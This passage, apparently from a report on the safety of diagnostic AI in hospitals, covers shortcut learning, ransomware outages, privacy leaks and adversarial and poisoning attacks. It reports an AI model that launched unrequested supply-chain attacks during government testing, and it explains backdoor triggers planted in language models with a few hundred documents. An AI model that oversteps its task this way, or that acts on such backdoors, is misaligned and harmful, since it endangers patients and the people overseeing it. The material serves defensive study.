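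Differences between hospitals remained. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia had to set it at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60%. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of alerts were correct. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

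### Right answers from the wrong cue

The old Epic model used whether a patient was receiving antibiotics as an input. Antibiotics accompany sepsis largely because a doctor already suspects an infection, so a model that relies on them will tend to perform best where it is least needed. Shortcuts in images are harder to spot because nobody chooses which features the model uses.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. They had 158,323 films from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network in Indiana. A model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai films had an AUC of 0.931 on new films from the same two sources, but 0.815 on films from Indiana.

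The AUC of 0.931 on the mixed films overstated how well the model could detect pneumonia. The same model scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on NIH films alone. It did better on the mixture because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films were labelled as pneumonia and only 1.2% of the NIH films, so a film with pneumonia probably came from Mount Sinai and one without probably came from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film, without looking at the lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861.

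A network can easily follow such a rule. One trained to identify the hospital a film came from was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai films. One clue was the metal token that radiographers place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most regions were enough on their own.

To find out whether the pneumonia models exploited this, Zech and colleagues assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They held the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% and varied only how it was divided:

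| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital where a film was taken became a better predictor of the disease, the models scored higher on films from the hospitals they were trained on and lower on films from Indiana. A buyer who saw only the results from the training hospitals would have picked the model that did worst in Indiana.

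The estimates for Indiana are imprecise because only 39 of its films showed pneumonia. Performance fell significantly in only three of the five comparisons between hospitals, and models trained at a single hospital did about as well in Indiana as at their own hospital. But the experiment varied little besides the shortcut, so it is strong evidence that shortcuts can cause such losses in performance.

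Even within one hospital, differences between scanners can give a model misleading clues to disease. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable films taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 films. The two areas used scanners from different manufacturers, and one of them stored its images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41% of films against 33%), so the make of the scanner was a clue to the disease.

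This clue is informative, because ward patients are more likely to have pneumonia, and a good doctor takes that into account. But the doctor already knows which ward the patient is on, so a tool that reports it back as a pneumonia score adds nothing and may lead the doctor to count the same fact twice. The clue also disappears when the hospital buys new scanners. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US research workshop, holds that a model that gives a correct prediction for wrong reasons should count as unsafe. That seems too strict for a stable clue that the hospital knows about, but it is sensible for one that nobody has noticed, because nobody can foresee when it will fail.

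For collapsed lungs, the known shortcut is the chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to let the air out. Zech and colleagues point out that drains appear on many of the NIH films labelled as a collapsed lung, so a model might learn to detect drains. In an invented example, a maker's test set contains 1,000 collapsed lungs, 600 of them with a drain. The tool flags 588 of the 600 with a drain and 312 of the 400 without one, so its overall sensitivity is 90%. But the patients with drains are already being treated. For those without, who still need a doctor to find the collapse, the sensitivity is 78%.

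Researchers are especially likely to give a model a shortcut when they collect images of sick and healthy people from different places, as many did in the rush of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) warns of this and describes a model whose accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16% on scans from another dataset.

If developers know the cue, they can train the model not to rely on it. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a model trained so that its answer did not depend on whether the X-rays had passed through the chest from front to back, as they usually do at the bedside, or from back to front. The model did better at outside hospitals than one trained in the standard way. The method cannot remove a cue that the developers have not thought of, so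 models still need to be tested at hospitals that supplied no training data.

### Measuring the loss on portable films

Suppose a test shows that the tool's sensitivity is 70% on portable films, instead of the assumed 90%, and remains 90% on other films (these figures are again invented). Of the 200 patients with a collapsed lung on portable films, the tool would miss 60 instead of 20. It would still miss 80 of the other 800 patients, so the total would be 140 misses a year instead of 100. If delay harms one in ten missed patients, 14 would be harmed each year instead of 10.

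Overall sensitivity falls only from 90% to 86%, which a buyer might accept as ordinary variation between tests, but the risk of being missed triples for bedside patients. The hospitals should check other groups this way, such as children or patients from a particular site. Gourabathina and colleagues found a similar difference in language models, which made about 7% more errors for female than for male patients when the messages contained extra spaces.

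Results by group show where the tool fails, and testing it at increasing levels of a defect such as blur can help to explain why. The maker could take sharp films of confirmed cases, blur them in steps and test the tool at each step. Suppose sensitivity is 90% with no blur or slight blur, 88% with moderate blur and 40% with severe blur. The average over the four levels is 77%, which is not close to the result at any of them. If the stated minimum were 85%, the maker could say that the tool tolerates moderate blur but not severe blur. Real portable films may give worse results than these, because they also differ in posture and equipment, while artificial blur changes nothing else in the film.

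The scores also need to be checked. A model is well calibrated if its scores match the observed frequencies, so that about 20 in every 100 films with a score of 20% show a collapsed lung. If 35 in every 100 portable films with that score show one, the scores are too low, and a threshold that suits department films will miss too many cases at the bedside. The hospitals could lower the threshold for portable films and accept more false alarms. This helps as long as the tool still ranks sick patients above healthy ones. Changing the threshold cannot recover the information lost when blur hides the edge of the lung.

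### What it costs to let the tool abstain

The hospitals could instead stop the tool from judging films that it reads badly. Suppose they add a quality gate that measures the sharpness of each film before the tool reads it. The gate rejects 5,000 of the 20,000 portable films a year and sends them to a radiologist for urgent reading. These films show 80 collapsed lungs, 48 of which the tool would have missed. If the radiologists find all 80 promptly, 92 misses remain, and about 9 patients a year come to harm instead of 14.

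This requires 5,000 urgent human readings, about 14 a day and about 104 for each miss avoided. The tool would have flagged roughly 280 of these films anyway, if its specificity is the same at the bedside, but nearly all the rest are extra. They roughly double the number of healthy patients' films that are read ahead of others, which lengthens the wait for somebody with a perforated bowel.

Whether that is a good bargain depends on the alternatives. Coverage is the share of inputs on which a model gives an output, and lower coverage usually buys a lower error rate on the inputs that remain. The hospitals could trade the two off as follows (invented figures):

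| | Coverage | Films sent straight to urgent human reading | Cases missed | Sensitivity on films the tool reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 100% | 0 | 140 | 86% |
| Quality gate | 95% | 5,000 | 92 | 90% |
| Tool reads no portable films | 80% | 20,000 | 80 | 90% |

Replacing the gate with a complete ban on portable films would require another 15,000 urgent readings to avoid 12 more misses, or 1,250 readings per miss avoided. The gate requires far fewer readings per miss avoided because it picks out the films that the tool reads badly. Rejecting 5,000 portable films at random would have removed only about 15 of the tool's misses instead of 48. A hospital can use this comparison with random rejection to judge whether a gate is worth having.

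With the gate in place, the maker could again truthfully advertise a sensitivity of 90%, because the tool flags 828 of the 920 cases it still reads. A buyer should therefore ask for the coverage as well as the error rate, and for both by group, since coverage is 95% overall but only 75% at the bedside.

In the study of Epic's second model, Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and disregarded scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet. They therefore left out patients who developed sepsis within that hour without a blood count, who made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The 60% sensitivity applies to the remaining 69.9%, or about 42% of all cases. This is not necessarily a defect, since doctors may well recognise sepsis unaided in patients who arrive with it. But a hospital would be wrong to expect the model to warn of 60% of its sepsis cases.

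Abstention protects patients only if somebody acts on it. If the invented hospitals left the 5,000 rejected films in the ordinary queue, all 80 patients with a collapsed lung in that group would wait, including the 32 whom the tool would have flagged. With the 92 remaining misses, 172 patients would be delayed, compared with 140 without the gate. The Thai patients whom the system sent to another clinic faced a similar burden.

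A gate that measures sharpness will pass a sharp film even if the patient was lying flat or the hospital bought the scanner after the tool was trained. Developers can build checks that reject films that look too different from the training data, but they then have to decide how much difference to allow. *Science of Safe AI* observes that each new patient might fall outside the training data in some respect. Rejecting every unfamiliar film could leave the tool with almost nothing to read, so hospitals have to accept some and test which differences matter.

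## Security: patient data and continuity of the service

A hospital can measure how often blur or an unfamiliar scanner accidentally degrades films. But attackers choose what to damage and when, so a year without an attack is weak evidence that the next year will also pass without one.

For the invented tool, integrity means that the film is unaltered, the tool runs the model its maker tested, and the flag reaches the radiologist unchanged. Availability means that the flag arrives in time to affect the order of the queue. Breaches of confidentiality, the third aim of security, are the hardest to undo, because a hospital cannot take back a stolen record the way it can end an outage by rebuilding its systems.

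Suppose the invented tool runs on its maker's computers. A film travels from the scanner across the hospital network to the image archive, and from there to the maker's cloud (servers that many customers share over the internet). The model scores it and the flag travels back. Every few months the maker also sends the hospitals a software update. An attacker could interfere at any of these points:

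| Part of the service | What an attacker who controls it could do |
|---|---|
| Scanner | Stop it working, or change films before anyone sees them |
| Hospital network | Intercept films and results, or cut the tool off from both |
| Image archive | Copy, alter or lock years of patients' films |
| Maker's cloud | Do the same to films from every hospital that sends them there |
| Model | Copy it, replace it, or extract information about the patients in its training data |
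| Update channel | Send corrupted software to every customer, apparently from the maker |

The hospitals control only the scanner, the network and the archive, and depend on the maker for the rest. In security, a threat is a possible deliberate attack, and a vulnerability is the weakness it would use. Some threats could change a diagnosis, and these need their own defences. In the two best-documented recent attacks on health services, the attackers instead copied data, locked the systems and demanded money.

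### Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare, part of the US company UnitedHealth Group, passes insurance claims, payments and prescription checks between hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. It processes 15 billion transactions a year and handles one in three patient records, according to the American Hospital Association's *AHA Survey* (2024).

On 12 February 2024, criminals used stolen login details to enter a portal that staff used for remote work. Andrew Witty, then UnitedHealth's chief executive, described the attack to the US Senate in *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (2024). The portal lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires both a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. A statement in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2024) calls such authentication "a relatively basic protection". The intruders moved through the company's systems and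 copied data for nine days. On 21 February they released ransomware, software that encrypts files so that they cannot be read without a key the attackers offer to sell.

The company did not yet know how the intruders had got in, so it disconnected its data centres at once. Witty said that this was extremely disruptive but kept the attack from spreading to other organisations. Some of the lost availability therefore resulted from containing the attack. A hospital with an infected supplier would face the same choice between keeping the connection and containing the attack.

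UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom to have the stolen data deleted, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Nebraska AG’s Lawsuit Against Change Healthcare Survives Motion to Dismiss*. The ransomware group kept the money and shut down without paying the partner who had carried out the attack. The partner still had a copy of the data and took it to another group, which demanded a second ransom. UnitedHealth did not pay it. A working decryption key can restore availability, but the victim cannot check that the thieves have deleted every copy of the data, so payment cannot restore confidentiality.

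The company took more than a year to establish how many people the theft affected. HHS's *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions* records that the company first reported a placeholder of 500, then 100 million in October 2024, and finally about 192.7 million in July 2025. That is more than half the US population, although The HIPAA Journal notes that the company could not remove every duplicate. The stolen data included medical and billing information and Social Security numbers. Witty said in May 2024 that the company had found no evidence that full medical histories were stolen.

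The American Hospital Association surveyed hospitals about three weeks after the attack, and nearly 1,000 replied. Of these, 94% reported financial effects and 74% a direct effect on patient care. Nearly 40% said that patients had difficulty getting care because insurers' approvals were delayed. These figures show how widespread the disruption was, although badly affected hospitals may have been more likely to reply. The survey did not count patients harmed.

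Services recovered at different speeds. By 7 March, 99% of the pharmacies that had used the system could process claims again, but on 1 May payments were still at about 86% of their earlier level. Nebraska alleges in its lawsuit that the company had not isolated its backups from its main systems, which let the intruder disable both. A court has allowed the case to proceed but has not ruled on whether the allegation is true.

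### Synnovis

The attack on Synnovis provides much better evidence of harm to patients. Synnovis, a partnership between two London hospital trusts and the laboratory company SYNLAB, runs blood tests and other laboratory work for hospitals and general practitioners (GPs) in south-east London. On 3 June 2024, the criminal group Qilin attacked it with ransomware, which affected almost all of its IT systems, according to Synnovis (2025).

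In the first week, the area's laboratories worked at about 10% of normal capacity. NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024) reports that the two trusts postponed 814 planned procedures, 97 of them cancer treatments, and that 18 donated organs went to other trusts. Emergency departments stayed open, and other hospitals took some of the sickest patients. The health service asked for more donors with type O blood, which hospitals can give to many patients without matching their blood type. By 22 September, the two trusts had postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to provisional NHS England figures.

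Harm to patients from the Synnovis attack was harder to count than postponed appointments. The local NHS first recorded 5 cases of moderate harm, 114 of low harm and none of severe harm. Bloomberg later obtained data that included two severe cases, according to Digital Health's *Synnovis cyber attack caused two cases of severe patient harm*. The Health Service Journal then counted 170 cases in which care had suffered (1 severe, 14 moderate and 155 low), according to the BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* (2025). The counts may differ because they cover different organisations or because staff reclassified some cases. All of them probably miss some harm, since staff can report a case only if they connect a patient's decline with a late test.

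King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust investigated one patient's death and found several contributing factors, including "a long wait for a blood test result" caused by the attack. The trust did not say how much the wait contributed compared with the other factors, and it kept the patient's age and the date of death confidential. The finding does not show that the attack alone killed the patient, but it does show that the attack contributed to the death by preventing the laboratory from reporting on time, which left doctors waiting for a result.

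British police are considering whether to investigate the death as a homicide, according to Infostart's *Először felelhet egy hacker emberölés miatt* (2026), a Hungarian article based on a BBC report. German police are holding a man they accuse of being a senior member of Qilin, but over a different attack, on a logistics company.

Synnovis rebuilt its blood-transfusion platform within four months and had rebuilt more than 75 applications by November 2024, according to PublicTechnology's *Synnovis concludes probe into complex NHS cyberattack* (2025). The company's accounts put the cost of the cyberattack at £33 million, and NHS papers put the loss to the local health service at £35.7 million, though these sums may overlap (HSJ, 2025).

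The breach of confidentiality has lasted longer than the outage. Qilin published more than 400 gigabytes of data in fragments, and investigators needed over a year to work out which organisations' patients were affected. Hospital trusts were still announcing in June 2026 that their patients were among them, according to Computer Weekly's *Scale of Synnovis breach widens as Essex NHS Trust comes forward*. One trust, in Bedfordshire, reported stolen data on just under 30,000 patients, apparently from tests done before November 2020. Those patients gained nothing from Synnovis still having the old results in 2024, so deleting data that nobody needs any longer would protect patients with little loss.

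### What an outage would do to the invented tool

Both cases matter for diagnostic AI, even though neither was an attack on an AI model, because diagnostic AI depends on the same networks, archives and suppliers. Ransomware that locks an image archive also stops any model that reads from it, even if the attacker does not know the model exists. Both cases also show how one supplier's failure can disrupt many hospitals, as it would if a hundred hospitals sent their films to one AI company's cloud.

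However, a hospital can manage more easily without a queue-sorting tool than without a laboratory. Radiologists can still read X-rays without the tool's flags, but doctors need a blood test to measure a patient's potassium.

Suppose an attack disables the hypothetical tool for ten days. With 1,000 cases a year, about 27 patients with a collapsed lung would arrive in that time, and the tool would flag none of them. If the delay harms one in ten of the patients affected, the outage would harm about 2.7 patients. A working tool would miss about 2.7 of the 27, and the delay would harm about 0.27. The outage would therefore harm about 2.5 more patients than if the tool were working.

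This assumes that the hospitals only return to the ordinary queue. They could also have a doctor glance at each of the roughly 2,700 films taken in those ten days. If the doctor misses 15% of the cases, as in the earlier example, about four patients wait and about 0.4 are harmed. The hospitals would need to plan this in advance, because few have a doctor free to look at 270 extra films a day.

The result is worse if the attack also locks the image archive. Radiologists might then have to read films on the scanners' own screens, and many films could go unread overnight. If that raised the chance of harm to 0.3, the figure used earlier for overnight delays, about 8 of the 27 patients would be harmed. The calculation leaves out patients with pneumonia or a perforated bowel, who would also wait.

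An outage can also go unnoticed. If the connection to the maker's cloud fails but the radiologists' screens look normal, every film appears without a flag, and staff may assume the tool has found nothing wrong. The tool normally raises about 16 flags a day, so a day without any would be very unusual. The hospitals could set an alarm for such a day at almost no cost.

If a ten-day outage of the tool alone happened once in ten years, it would harm about 0.25 extra patients a year on average, compared with the 10 a year harmed by the tool's ordinary misses. On these invented figures, raising sensitivity by one percentage point would spare one patient a year, more than preventing every such outage would. That would change if the hospitals relied on the tool more heavily. A breast screening programme that had cut its staff to match the 44% saving in reading work in the MASAI trial would face almost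 80% more reading on the day the AI stopped.

### Attackers who use AI

The attackers who broke into Change Healthcare needed little skill to use a stolen password. They then had to move through the network, find valuable data and take control of more systems, which was harder. An AI model that can carry out long technical tasks could do some of this work for attackers who lack the skill or time.

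The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimates how fast this ability is growing. A common measure is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the institute estimated that this time was doubling every 4.2 months on tasks set by METR, a US research organisation. At that rate it would grow about sevenfold in a year. METR's tasks are mostly general software work, so the figure is only indirect evidence about attacks.

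A later test is more directly relevant to hospitals. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute tested it in a simulation with the company's filters against cyber misuse switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside its task without being asked to, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through a supplier's software, as a corrupted update to the invented tool would.

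These percentages depend on how often a model tries such an attack as well as how often it succeeds, so a model told to attack might succeed more often. But the released version has filters, and a real network may have defences that the simulation lacked. The percentages don't measure how likely it is that somebody will attack a hospital this way, but they are a good reason for hospitals to ask how a maker protects its update channel, and not to assume that only a few highly skilled groups could exploit a weakness there.

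### Records that leak through the model

Someone may learn about a hospital's patients without entering its network, by querying a model trained on their records. A model can learn general patterns from the records, such as that people with diabetes often receive insulin. When a patient is unusual, training may instead store details of that patient's record in the model, which is called memorisation.

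*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) proposes tests for the risk that a model will reveal patient data it memorized in training. It covers models trained on health records written as sequences of medical codes, and assumes that an outsider can only enter prompts and read the output. The risk can remain even after a hospital has removed names and other identifying details as the law requires.

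Suppose a man knows a colleague's age, the month she broke her wrist and the year she had a child. He enters these as codes, and the model continues the sequence with a diagnosis of HIV. Leaving out her name does not protect her, because he already knows whose history he entered. But the diagnosis may be a guess based on similar patients. A tester could check this by entering the histories of comparable women who were not in the training data. If the model gave HIV a probability of 40% for the colleague and 0.5% for the others, it would very probably have memorised her record. If it gave 40% for all of them, it would have learned a general pattern.

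The paper's tests are meant to help distinguish memorisation from generalisation. They concentrate on practical threats to privacy, so it matters how much an attacker must already know. A leak that requires 50 correct codes from a patient's file mostly helps people who can already see the file, while one that requires an age and two dates could help an employer or a former partner.

An attacker using membership inference tries only to find out whether a given person's record was in the training data. A model is often more confident about records it was trained on than about similar new ones. The attacker enters the person's record and guesses that it was included if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold.

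Suppose an attacker has the records of 1,000 people, of whom 100 were in a model's training data (invented figures). The attack picks out 60 of those 100 but also 90 of the other 900, so 40% of the 150 people it names were in the data. As with the X-ray tool's flags, most of the positive results are false, but the probability that a named person was in the data has still risen from 10% to 40%.

The harm depends on what membership in the training data reveals about a patient. For the invented tool, it would reveal that the patient once had a chest X-ray at a hospital that supplied training films, and the attacker would need the film itself to find out. If a model had been trained only on data from patients of an HIV clinic, membership would reveal the diagnosis.

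### Differential privacy

Testing can reveal a leak but cannot rule out a cleverer attack. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and other computer scientists introduced in 2006, instead puts a mathematical limit on what any attack can learn about one person's participation. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ only in one patient's record. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and S any set of possible results. M is differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

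P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε P[M(D′) in S] + δ

Adding or removing one patient's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. So ε limits how much the trained model can depend on any one patient. If ε and δ are both 0, no patient's record affects the model, so it learns nothing from the data. With ε at 1, a probability can grow by a factor of about 2.7. With ε at 8, the factor is almost 3,000, which is almost no guarantee, although known attacks may achieve much less than the limit allows.

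The definition applies directly to membership inference, because S can be the set of models that would lead the attacker to name a particular person. In the invented attack, the attacker wrongly named 10% of the people who were not in the data. If ε were 1 and δ negligible, an attack with that error rate could correctly name at most about 27 of the 100 people who were in the data, instead of 60. Even at that limit, only about 23% of the people it named would have been in the data.

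The allowance δ has to be very small. A procedure that published each patient's whole record with a probability of 1 in 100,000, and otherwise revealed nothing, would satisfy the definition with δ at 1 in 100,000. With 100,000 patients, it would publish one patient's record on average.

A buyer also needs to know whether the privacy guarantee covers each film or each patient. If the maker protects each film with an ε of 1, a patient with ten films in the training data has an ε of 10 for all of them together, and the factor rises from 2.7 to about 22,000. Hospital patients often have many films, and the sickest have the most, so a guarantee for each patient protects them much better than one for each film with the same ε.

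Developers usually achieve differential privacy by capping how much each example can change the model at each step of training and then adding random noise. This can make the model less accurate. Even a strong privacy guarantee does not stop people from drawing conclusions about an individual from general patterns. If a model learns that smoking causes lung disease, an insurer can use this against a smoker whose record was never in the data.

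Differential privacy also does not protect the original records, because it only limits what a model reveals. It would not have protected the files stolen from Synnovis, which included material from an administrative drive, according to Digital Health's *NHS providers reviewing stolen data published by cyber criminals* (2025). A hospital that can afford only one improvement should probably secure its archive and remote logins, since an intruder there can copy whole records, including names, without having to infer anything from a model.

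## Deliberate manipulation of what the model sees or learns

Some attackers might want to change patients' diagnoses rather than copy their records. They can try to alter the data a model receives or corrupt the data it learns from. Such an attack breaches security, but it works only if the model is not robust to the change.

### Stage, access and knowledge

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) sort attacks partly by stage. Poisoning attacks happen during training, and evasion attacks happen once a model is in use. The taxonomy also sorts attacks by what the attacker controls, such as training examples, their labels, the model's internal numbers or its inputs. In a hospital, the main attacks on a model's answers might look like this:

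| Attack | Stage | What the attacker controls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Use | An input | A film altered so that the tool no longer flags a visible collapse |
| Data poisoning | Training | Some of the training data | Films with false labels in the collection that the tool learns from |
| Model poisoning | Training or supply | The model's internal numbers | A corrupted update that makes the tool miss more cases |
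| Prompt injection | Use | Text or images that a language model reads | A line hidden in a referral letter that changes the model's summary |

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal numbers and training data. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, and a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge of the model. Few outsiders have white-box knowledge, but makers should still test against white-box attacks because they show how badly a model can fail.

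Keeping a model's details secret gives it only limited protection. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods, which work without access to those details, typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool an image classifier. An attacker can also train a substitute model and find changes that fool it, which often fool the real model too. If the maker of the invented tool let anyone upload films to a demonstration page, an attacker might need no other access.

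### Altered images and worst-case error

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, to make the model get it wrong. For the invented tool, it could be an X-ray that the tool does not flag even though any radiologist would still see the collapsed lung.

Ordinary tests measure average error. Let f be the tool, x a film, y the correct answer, and L the loss, which is 1 if the tool is wrong and 0 if it is right. The average error is

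E[L(f(x), y)]

where E is the average over the films the tool is likely to meet. Now let δ be a change to the film, and Δ the set of changes the attacker may make, such as altering the brightness of each pixel by up to 1%. The worst-case error is

E[max L(f(x + δ), y)], with the maximum taken over every δ in Δ

For each film, the attacker chooses the most damaging change from Δ, so a film counts as an error if even one allowed change fools the tool.

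Suppose (with invented figures) the tool flags 900 of the 1,000 films that show a collapse, and still flags 890 after somebody adds random noise within the 1% limit. An attacker who searches for the most damaging change within the same limit might remove the flag from 700 of the 900. Sensitivity is then 90% on ordinary films, 89% under random noise and 20% in the worst case. A maker who tested the tool only on noisy or blurred films would not discover the drop to 20%.

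The difference arises because an image has so many pixels. A simplified tool might multiply the brightness of each of a million pixels by a weight of plus or minus 0.00001 and add up the results. If each pixel changes by one brightness level in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.01. If every pixel changes in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 10, a thousand times as much. Neural networks are more complicated, but a white-box attacker can calculate how the score responds to each pixel and exploit it in much the same way.

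In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues warned in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* that deliberately altered images could mislead medical image classifiers, and that people with a financial interest in a diagnosis would have a motive to alter them. The same year, Mirsky and colleagues used a neural network to add and remove signs of lung cancer on CT scans (three-dimensional X-ray images), and misled both radiologists and software.

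An adversarial example hides the collapsed lung only from the tool, so the patient waits, as after any other miss, until a radiologist finds the collapse. If someone erased the collapse from the film, as Mirsky and colleagues erased tumours, the radiologist would miss it too, and the patient might go untreated until somebody took another X-ray.

Signed images would protect against both kinds. The scanner computes a short code, called a hash, from the image file, and the hash changes if even one pixel changes. The scanner then signs the hash with a secret key, and the tool and the radiologists' screens check the signature before using the image. This detects any change to the image between the scanner and the reader. It doesn't help if the attacker controls the scanner or has stolen its key, and ordinary compression or cropping also breaks the signature unless the software that does it signs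 the new version.

Developers can also make the model itself harder to fool through adversarial training, in which they generate adversarial examples during training, label them correctly, and train the model on them as well. Vassilev and colleagues count this among the few defences that have held up, although it makes training more expensive and usually reduces accuracy somewhat on unaltered images. It also protects best against the kinds of change that the developers thought to include.

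Many other defences have failed. Vassilev and colleagues describe one team that got past 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another that got past 13 published defences by designing an attack for each. The original tests used weaker attacks. A maker's claim that its tool "resists adversarial attacks" is therefore worth little unless the testers knew how the defence worked and tried to defeat it.

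### A guarantee within a radius

Even a good test cannot rule out an attack that nobody has invented yet. Randomised smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee, though a narrow one. Developers make many copies of a film, add random noise to each, run the model on all of them, and take the most common answer as the result. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise at each pixel, pA the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and pB the probability that it gets the next most common one. The result then stays the same for any change to the film smaller than

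R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. R is a distance, and the change to an image can be compared with it by taking the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel.

Suppose brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, and σ is 0.25. The model flags 90% of the noisy copies of a film, so pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so R is 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32. No change to the film smaller than R can remove the flag.

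The guarantee works because altering the film shifts all of its noisy copies by the same amount. A change of size 0.32 shifts them by 0.32/0.25, or 1.28 standard deviations. In the worst case, this reduces the share of flagged copies from 90% to 50%. Any smaller change leaves most copies flagged.

A radius of 0.32 is small. If the tool shrinks each film to 224 by 224 pixels, an attacker who changes every pixel equally can change each by only 0.0014 and stay within the radius. That is about a third of one brightness level on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Erasing a rim of air that covers 500 pixels, changing each by 0.1, produces a change of about 2.2, seven times the radius. Moving the whole film sideways by one pixel can also exceed the radius, though a radiologist would hardly notice.

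The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the answer is right. If the tool misses a collapse on the original film, the guarantee means only that the tool will still miss it after small changes. It doesn't cover poisoned training data either, since a model that has learned something false can be stable. Each film has its own radius. If the model flagged 60% of the noisy copies, R would be 0.06, and at 50% it would be zero. In practice, developers estimate pA from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty.

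Formal verification aims at a similar guarantee by proving that no allowed change to the input alters the answer. Vassilev and colleagues note that the computation it requires still limits its use on large networks. A hospital could reasonably treat a certified radius as evidence that faint alterations won't change the model's answer, but it would be a mistake to pay for one before the image archive checks signatures.

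### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means corrupting training data to change what a model learns. If the corrupted data makes the model worse on every image, the maker will probably notice in testing. A backdoor is harder to notice because it makes the model fail only on inputs that contain a particular trigger.

Suppose someone at a hospital that supplies training films adds a small mark to some films of collapsed lungs and labels them as healthy. The tool may learn that the mark means "no collapse". If it does, its sensitivity in tests remains 90%, because no test film carries the mark, but it will miss collapsed lungs in patients whose films do. This deliberately planted shortcut, called a backdoor, is much like the one available to Zech and colleagues' networks, which could identify a hospital from a metal token in the corner of the film.

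Researchers used to express the amount of poison an attack needs as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. This made large language models seem fairly safe, because they learn from so much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (internal numbers), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

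The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 planted documents, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. A share of 0.1% would have required about 155,000 documents of the same average length, and far fewer attackers could plant that many.

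The pattern was similar in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a task. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples this required changed little when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. This matters for medicine because many clinical models are fine-tuned versions of general ones.

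However, gibberish is easy to notice, and Anthropic describes the result as applying to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The team did not test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that models receive before release. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. Training a model to give subtly wrong medical advice might also take more than 250 documents.

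Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, trained a model on data that included 0.001% medical misinformation. Harmful responses to test prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. A hospital that chose between models by benchmark scores would therefore have had no reason to avoid the poisoned one.

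The same team built a filter that checks a model's output against a knowledge graph, a database of established relations such as which drug treats which disease. It caught 91.9% of harmful outputs, and 81.3% of the outputs it flagged were harmful. As with the X-ray tool, the 81.3% figure would fall if harmful outputs were rarer in use than in the test. Such a filter also cannot check claims that the database doesn't cover, such as those about a new drug.

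An attacker with access to a model can alter it directly, without tampering with its training data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers changed 1.1% of a language model's weights to insert false medical facts, and tested 1,025 of them. The model still performed well on other biomedical tasks.

Developers can screen training data for examples that look out of place. Vassilev and colleagues say that this works better when poisoned examples make up a fairly large share of the data, so 250 documents among many millions are close to the hardest case. Developers can also store a hash of each training file, which the FDA recommends, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*. The hash shows whether anyone has changed the file since it was stored, but not whether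 the label was already false when the file arrived.

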